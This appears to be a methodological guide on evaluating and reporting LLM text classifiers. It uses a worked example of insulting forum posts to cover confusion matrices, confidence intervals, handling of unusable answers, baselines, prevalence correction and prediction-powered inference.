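| Task and population | Category definitions, and the collection and dates to which the score applies | The same classifier can score very differently on another collection |
| Sampling | How the researcher chose the texts, with any weights | Oversampling positives raises precision and F1 |
| Labels and agreement | Number of annotators, their agreement before discussion, and how they settled disputes | Some of the classifier's apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference labels |
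| Split | Size of each set, when the researcher made the split, and how duplicates and shared authors were handled | A score on texts that shaped the prompt is too high |
| Configurations tried | Number of models, prompts and thresholds, and the texts used to compare them | The more configurations a researcher compares on a set, the less the best score on it means |
| Frozen configuration | Full prompt, settings, parsing rule, dated model version, provider and date of the run | A provider can change a model, and two providers can run the same model differently |
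| Confusion matrix | The count in every cell | Readers can calculate any other score, and usually its interval |
| Scores by category | Precision, recall and F1, with the number of texts | An average can hide a category in which the classifier fails |
| Intervals | Method, confidence level and number of relevant texts; for a bootstrap, also the resamples, the seed and whether it drew texts or authors | Two methods can give quite different intervals for a small sample |
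| Repeated runs | Number of runs, share of labels that changed, and which run the score describes | A vote over five runs is a different classifier from one run |
| Refusals and unusable answers | Their number in each category, and how the researcher scored them | Leaving them out can raise the score |
| Simple baseline | Score of a constant answer, and of a keyword list or older classifier | A high accuracy may require no understanding of the texts |
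| Data and code | Text identifiers, reference labels, model answers and scoring script | Others can find errors, or compare a new classifier on the same texts |

The first item also determines how wide the interval should be. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a particular benchmark from its "generalized accuracy". Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the selection of the questions. Someone who classifies a sample of texts to learn about a larger collection wants the wider interval.

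A report should score its baseline with the same metric as the main result. For F1, always answering "positive" is a fairer baseline than always answering "negative", which has an F1 of zero and makes almost any classifier's F1 look impressive. In the running example, always answering "positive" gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.20, so its F1 is 0.33.

The Canadian institute warns that companies may train later models on published test sets, and proposes withholding part of them. This risk matters most for benchmarks that people will reuse for years. A researcher who labelled 200 texts for one study can usually publish the labels once the study is over. If copyright or privacy rules out publishing the texts, a file with an identifier, a reference label and a model label for each text is enough to recalculate every score. The institute also asks evaluators to disclose any relationship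 with the model's developer.

### Answers without a usable label

A model sometimes returns something other than one of the categories. It may refuse to label a violent post, choose two categories or write an explanation that the parsing program can't read. If the scoring script drops these texts and most of them are hard to classify, the score goes up.

Suppose 10 of the 200 answers in the running example contained no usable label. Five were for positive texts and five for negative ones, and the researcher's program recorded all ten as "negative". They account for 5 of the 6 false negatives and 5 of the 152 true negatives. The table shows the scores under three rules for handling these answers.

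| Rule for the ten answers | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the texts | 181/190 = 0.953 | 34/42 = 0.81 | 34/35 = 0.97 | 68/77 = 0.88 |
| Count as "negative" | 186/200 = 0.930 | 34/42 = 0.81 | 34/40 = 0.85 | 68/82 = 0.83 |
| Count as wrong | 181/200 = 0.905 | 34/42 = 0.81 | 34/40 = 0.85 | 68/82 = 0.83 |

Dropping the texts raises recall from 0.85 to 0.97, although the classifier still finds the same 34 positives. Counting the answers as "negative" also inflates accuracy slightly, because five negatives that the model never labelled are counted as correct. The last two rows differ only in accuracy, because an unlabelled negative text is neither a false alarm nor a missed positive.

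The test should treat unusable answers the same way the researcher will treat them in the full collection. If the program will record them as "negative", the second row gives the right score. If people will label those texts instead, the researcher can report the score on the other 190, as long as they also report that the classifier leaves 5% of the texts to people (about 500 in a collection of 10,000). Excluding the texts with unusable answers from the later analysis is riskier. In this example, it would remove 12.5% of the positives but only 3% of the negatives, so the category would look rarer than it is.

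Many researchers have the program ask the model again when an answer is unusable. The number of retries is part of the configuration and should be the same in the test and the full run. When comparing two classifiers, researchers should score both on all the texts. Otherwise, a classifier that refuses the hardest texts has an advantage over one that tries them.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends reading the model's answers to find formatting errors and subtle refusals, which may not be visible in the total score. Searching for typical refusal phrases can help when there are too many answers to read.

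### Standard error or confidence interval

An F1 of "0.83 ± 0.05" is ambiguous. If 0.05 is the standard error, the 95% interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.93. If it is the 95% margin, the interval runs from 0.78 to 0.88, and the test set must be about four times as large as in the first case.

Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026) found results from leading AI companies that didn't make clear whether error bars showed standard errors or confidence intervals. Anthropic stated in one caption that the error bars came from bootstrap sampling, but not which of the two they showed. Scale AI printed a number after "±" without a label. The only report Arawjo came across that used 95% confidence intervals as error bars was from METR, which tests AI models.

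The main argument for standard errors is that other researchers can reuse them. Someone who combines several studies, or compares scores from two separate samples, needs the standard error of each result. A standard error is also a single number, so it fits easily in a crowded table.

The argument against standard-error bars is that readers overestimate how much they cover. A bar that extends one standard error in each direction contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but according to Arawjo people read it as nearly certain to contain it. Suppose two scores from separate samples have equal standard errors, and their bars just touch. The p-value for the difference is about 0.16 if the bars show one standard error, and about 0.006 if they show 95% intervals. A reader who doesn't know which kind of bar the chart uses can't tell which p-value applies.

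Standard errors are misleading for a perfect score on a small sample, because the usual formula gives zero. A single "±" figure also can't show an interval that extends further below the score than above it.

Researchers should print a 95% confidence interval beside each score and label it as one. If the texts are independent and the report includes the confusion matrix, the report can omit the standard errors, because readers can calculate them from the counts. If several texts share an author, readers can't calculate the standard errors from the counts alone, so the report should also give the clustered standard error.

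### A weak report and a better one

Researchers typically describe an LLM classifier in a paragraph like the following one. The category is insulting forum posts, and the counts come from the running example.

> We used a state-of-the-art LLM with a carefully engineered prompt to identify insulting posts. On a validation sample, the classifier reached an accuracy of 93% and an F1 of 0.96, which shows that its labels are reliable.

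Both scores are correct, but the F1 of 0.96 is for posts that are *not* insulting, and the F1 for insulting posts is 0.83. The next table explains this omission and the others.

| Phrase | What is missing | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| "a state-of-the-art LLM" | Name, dated version, provider and settings | Nobody can repeat the test, or check whether the model has changed since |
| "a carefully engineered prompt" | The prompt, and the number of prompts tried | Readers can't tell how much searching produced this one |
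| "insulting posts" | A definition, and the annotators' agreement | Readers don't know whether sarcasm counts, or whether people could agree on it |
| "a validation sample" | Its size, how the researchers drew it, and whether they also chose the prompt on it | The best of twenty equally good prompts would average an F1 of 0.89 on the texts used to choose it, instead of 0.83 |
| "an accuracy of 93%" | An interval and a baseline | The interval is 89% to 96%, and answering "not insulting" every time gives 80% |
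| "an F1 of 0.96" | The category | The score is for the common category rather than the one of interest |
| "its labels are reliable" | The purpose, and the types of error | About one in five posts that the classifier flags is not insulting |

The weak version is also silent about refusals and repeated runs. A better report needs more space, but still less than a page:

> The classifier labels a forum post as insulting if it attacks another user, directly or through sarcasm. We drew 300 posts at random from the 10,000 that appeared on the forum in September 2026. Before anyone read them, a program assigned 100 to a development set and 200 to a test set. Two people labelled every post independently. They agreed on 190 of the 200 test posts (κ = 0.84), and a third person decided the other 10. We compared 20 prompts for one model on the development set and froze the one with the highest F1.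 On 12 October 2026 we ran it on the test set with [model, dated version and provider] at temperature 1. All 200 answers contained a usable label. A second run changed 6 of the labels, and we report scores for the first run. The classifier found 34 of the 40 insulting posts and wrongly flagged 8 of the 160 others. Its F1 for insulting posts was 0.83 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.90), and its accuracy was 0.93 (0.89 to 0.96). Flagging every post would give an F1 of 0.33. A list of 30 insulting words found 16 of the 40 posts and wrongly flagged 10 others, for an F1 of 0.48.

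| Category | Test posts | Precision (95% interval) | Recall (95% interval) | F1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting | 40 | 34/42 = 0.81 (0.67–0.90) | 34/40 = 0.85 (0.71–0.93) | 0.83 (0.72–0.90) |
| Not insulting | 160 | 152/158 = 0.96 (0.92–0.98) | 152/160 = 0.95 (0.90–0.97) | 0.96 (0.93–0.97) |

> We calculated Wilson intervals for accuracy, precision and recall, and Wilson indirect intervals for F1. Most of the posts the classifier missed were sarcastic. The scores apply to posts from September 2026, and we have not tested the classifier on other months. The full prompt, post identifiers, annotators' labels, model answers and scoring script are at [address].

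The fractions in the table give the whole confusion matrix. Readers who care more about missed insults than false alarms, or who prefer another kind of interval, can calculate the figures they need from these two rows.

### Using the labels in later statistics

Researchers usually classify texts to answer a further question, such as how common insults are or whether one group of users writes more of them. Even when a classifier has a good F1, its remaining errors can bias both answers.

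#### Correcting a prevalence

The share of texts that a classifier labels positive includes the positives it finds and its false alarms:

share labelled positive = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives a correction that epidemiologists call the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*:

prevalence = (share labelled positive − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

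In the running example, recall is 0.85 and the false-positive rate is 0.05. If the classifier labels 2,100 of the 10,000 posts as insulting, the corrected prevalence is (0.21 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05), or 20%. The correction is small because the false alarms and missed posts nearly cancel. In the earlier collection, where 2% of texts were positive, the same classifier would label 6.6% of them positive, more than three times the true share. The formula corrects this to (0.066 − 0.05)/0.80, or 2%.

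The corrected figure depends on a recall and a false-positive rate estimated from only 200 texts. With the usual approximations, its standard error is about 2.2 percentage points in the first collection and 2.1 in the second. The estimates are therefore 20% ± 4 points, which is useful, and 2% ± 4 points, which doesn't show that the category exists in the second collection. For a rare category, even a small error in the false-positive rate is large relative to the estimate, so the test set needs many more negative texts.

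A researcher can also bootstrap the test texts and recalculate the corrected prevalence in each resample. *A bootstrapping approach to social media quantification* develops confidence intervals for this kind of estimate that account for classifier errors. These intervals were more accurate than those of earlier methods on four document classification tasks.

The Rogan–Gladen formula assumes that the classifier has the same recall and false-positive rate on the new collection as on the test set. If the new posts contain more sarcasm, recall may fall, which would make the corrected figure too low.

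#### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids this assumption by using a random sample of hand-labelled texts from the collection under study. It starts with the classifier's labels for all N texts and adds the average error on the n hand-labelled ones:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ classifier label + (1/n) × Σ (reference label − classifier label)

Each label is 1 for positive and 0 for negative. In the running example, the first part is 0.21. On the 200 test texts, the reference labels include 40 positives and the classifier's labels include 42, so the second part is (40 − 42)/200, or −0.01. The estimate is the sum of the two parts, 0.20.

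The standard error is about 0.019, compared with 0.028 for the 200 hand-labelled texts alone. Adding the classifier's 10,000 imperfect labels makes the estimate as precise as one from about 450 hand-labelled texts. The estimate is more precise because the classifier is right on most texts, so its errors vary less from text to text than the labels do, and 200 texts are enough to estimate the average error fairly well.

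A refined version gives less weight to the classifier's labels when they are poor. Arawjo uses this formula for its effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

ρ is the correlation between the classifier's labels and the reference labels. It is 0.79 in the example, so ρ² is 0.62 and the effective sample size is about 506. Arawjo recommends the method when ρ² is at least 0.4. At 0.4, the effective sample size is about one and a half times the number of hand labels. Below 0.2, the classifier adds almost nothing, and the researcher might as well analyse the hand-labelled texts alone.

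The hand-labelled texts must be a random sample that nobody used to write or choose the prompt. A held-out test set from the same collection meets both conditions, so researchers can use the same 200 texts to measure the classifier's F1 and to correct the prevalence estimate.

#### False findings from uncorrected labels

Classifier errors can also create a false difference between groups, as in the earlier example of two political parties. Suppose 20% of posts are insulting in each of two forums, and the classifier's recall is 0.85 in both. Its false-positive rate is 5% in the first and 8% in the second, where users joke more roughly. The classifier would label 21% of the first forum's posts and 23.4% of the second's as insulting. With 1,000 posts from each forum, this difference would usually not be significant. With 10,000 from each, it would be about four standard errors, and the researcher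 would report a difference that doesn't exist. Classifying more texts makes the false finding more likely, because it reduces random noise but leaves the bias unchanged.

Arawjo simulated this problem with LLM "judges" that score texts. There was no true difference between the groups, so a test at the 5% level should have found one 5% of the time. For yes-or-no labels, a biased judge whose agreement with people reached a kappa of 0.81 still gave false positives about 37% of the time. Higher kappas lowered the risk but did not remove it. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to normal only above 0.99. This is probably because a small consistent bias is easier to detect when the judge makes little random error. Tests that used prediction-powered inference kept the false positive rate near 5%.

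Arawjo also gives an example with real data, in which six LLMs rated 860 essays by English learners on four topics and their ratings were averaged. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the average ratings agreed with those of trained human raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66, which many researchers would report as "substantial agreement". In a standard test, the difference between topics was significant for the LLM ratings (p = 0.0002) but not for the human ratings of all 860 essays (p = 0.47). The LLMs had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06. Correcting the LLM ratings with the 30 human-rated essays per topic raised the p-value to 0.31. When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random selections of essays, the difference was significant in 5.0% of them.

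A researcher comparing groups has to correct for classifier error in each group separately, using hand-labelled texts from that group. Arawjo recommends 30 or more labelled texts per group, and no fewer than 15. If the classifier matches every hand label in such a small sample, the method treats it as error-free, just as the bootstrap does after 20 correct answers out of 20. To avoid this, Arawjo suggests adding one made-up false positive and one made-up false negative to each group's labelled texts, similar to the pseudo-count bootstrap, and disclosing the addition in the report.
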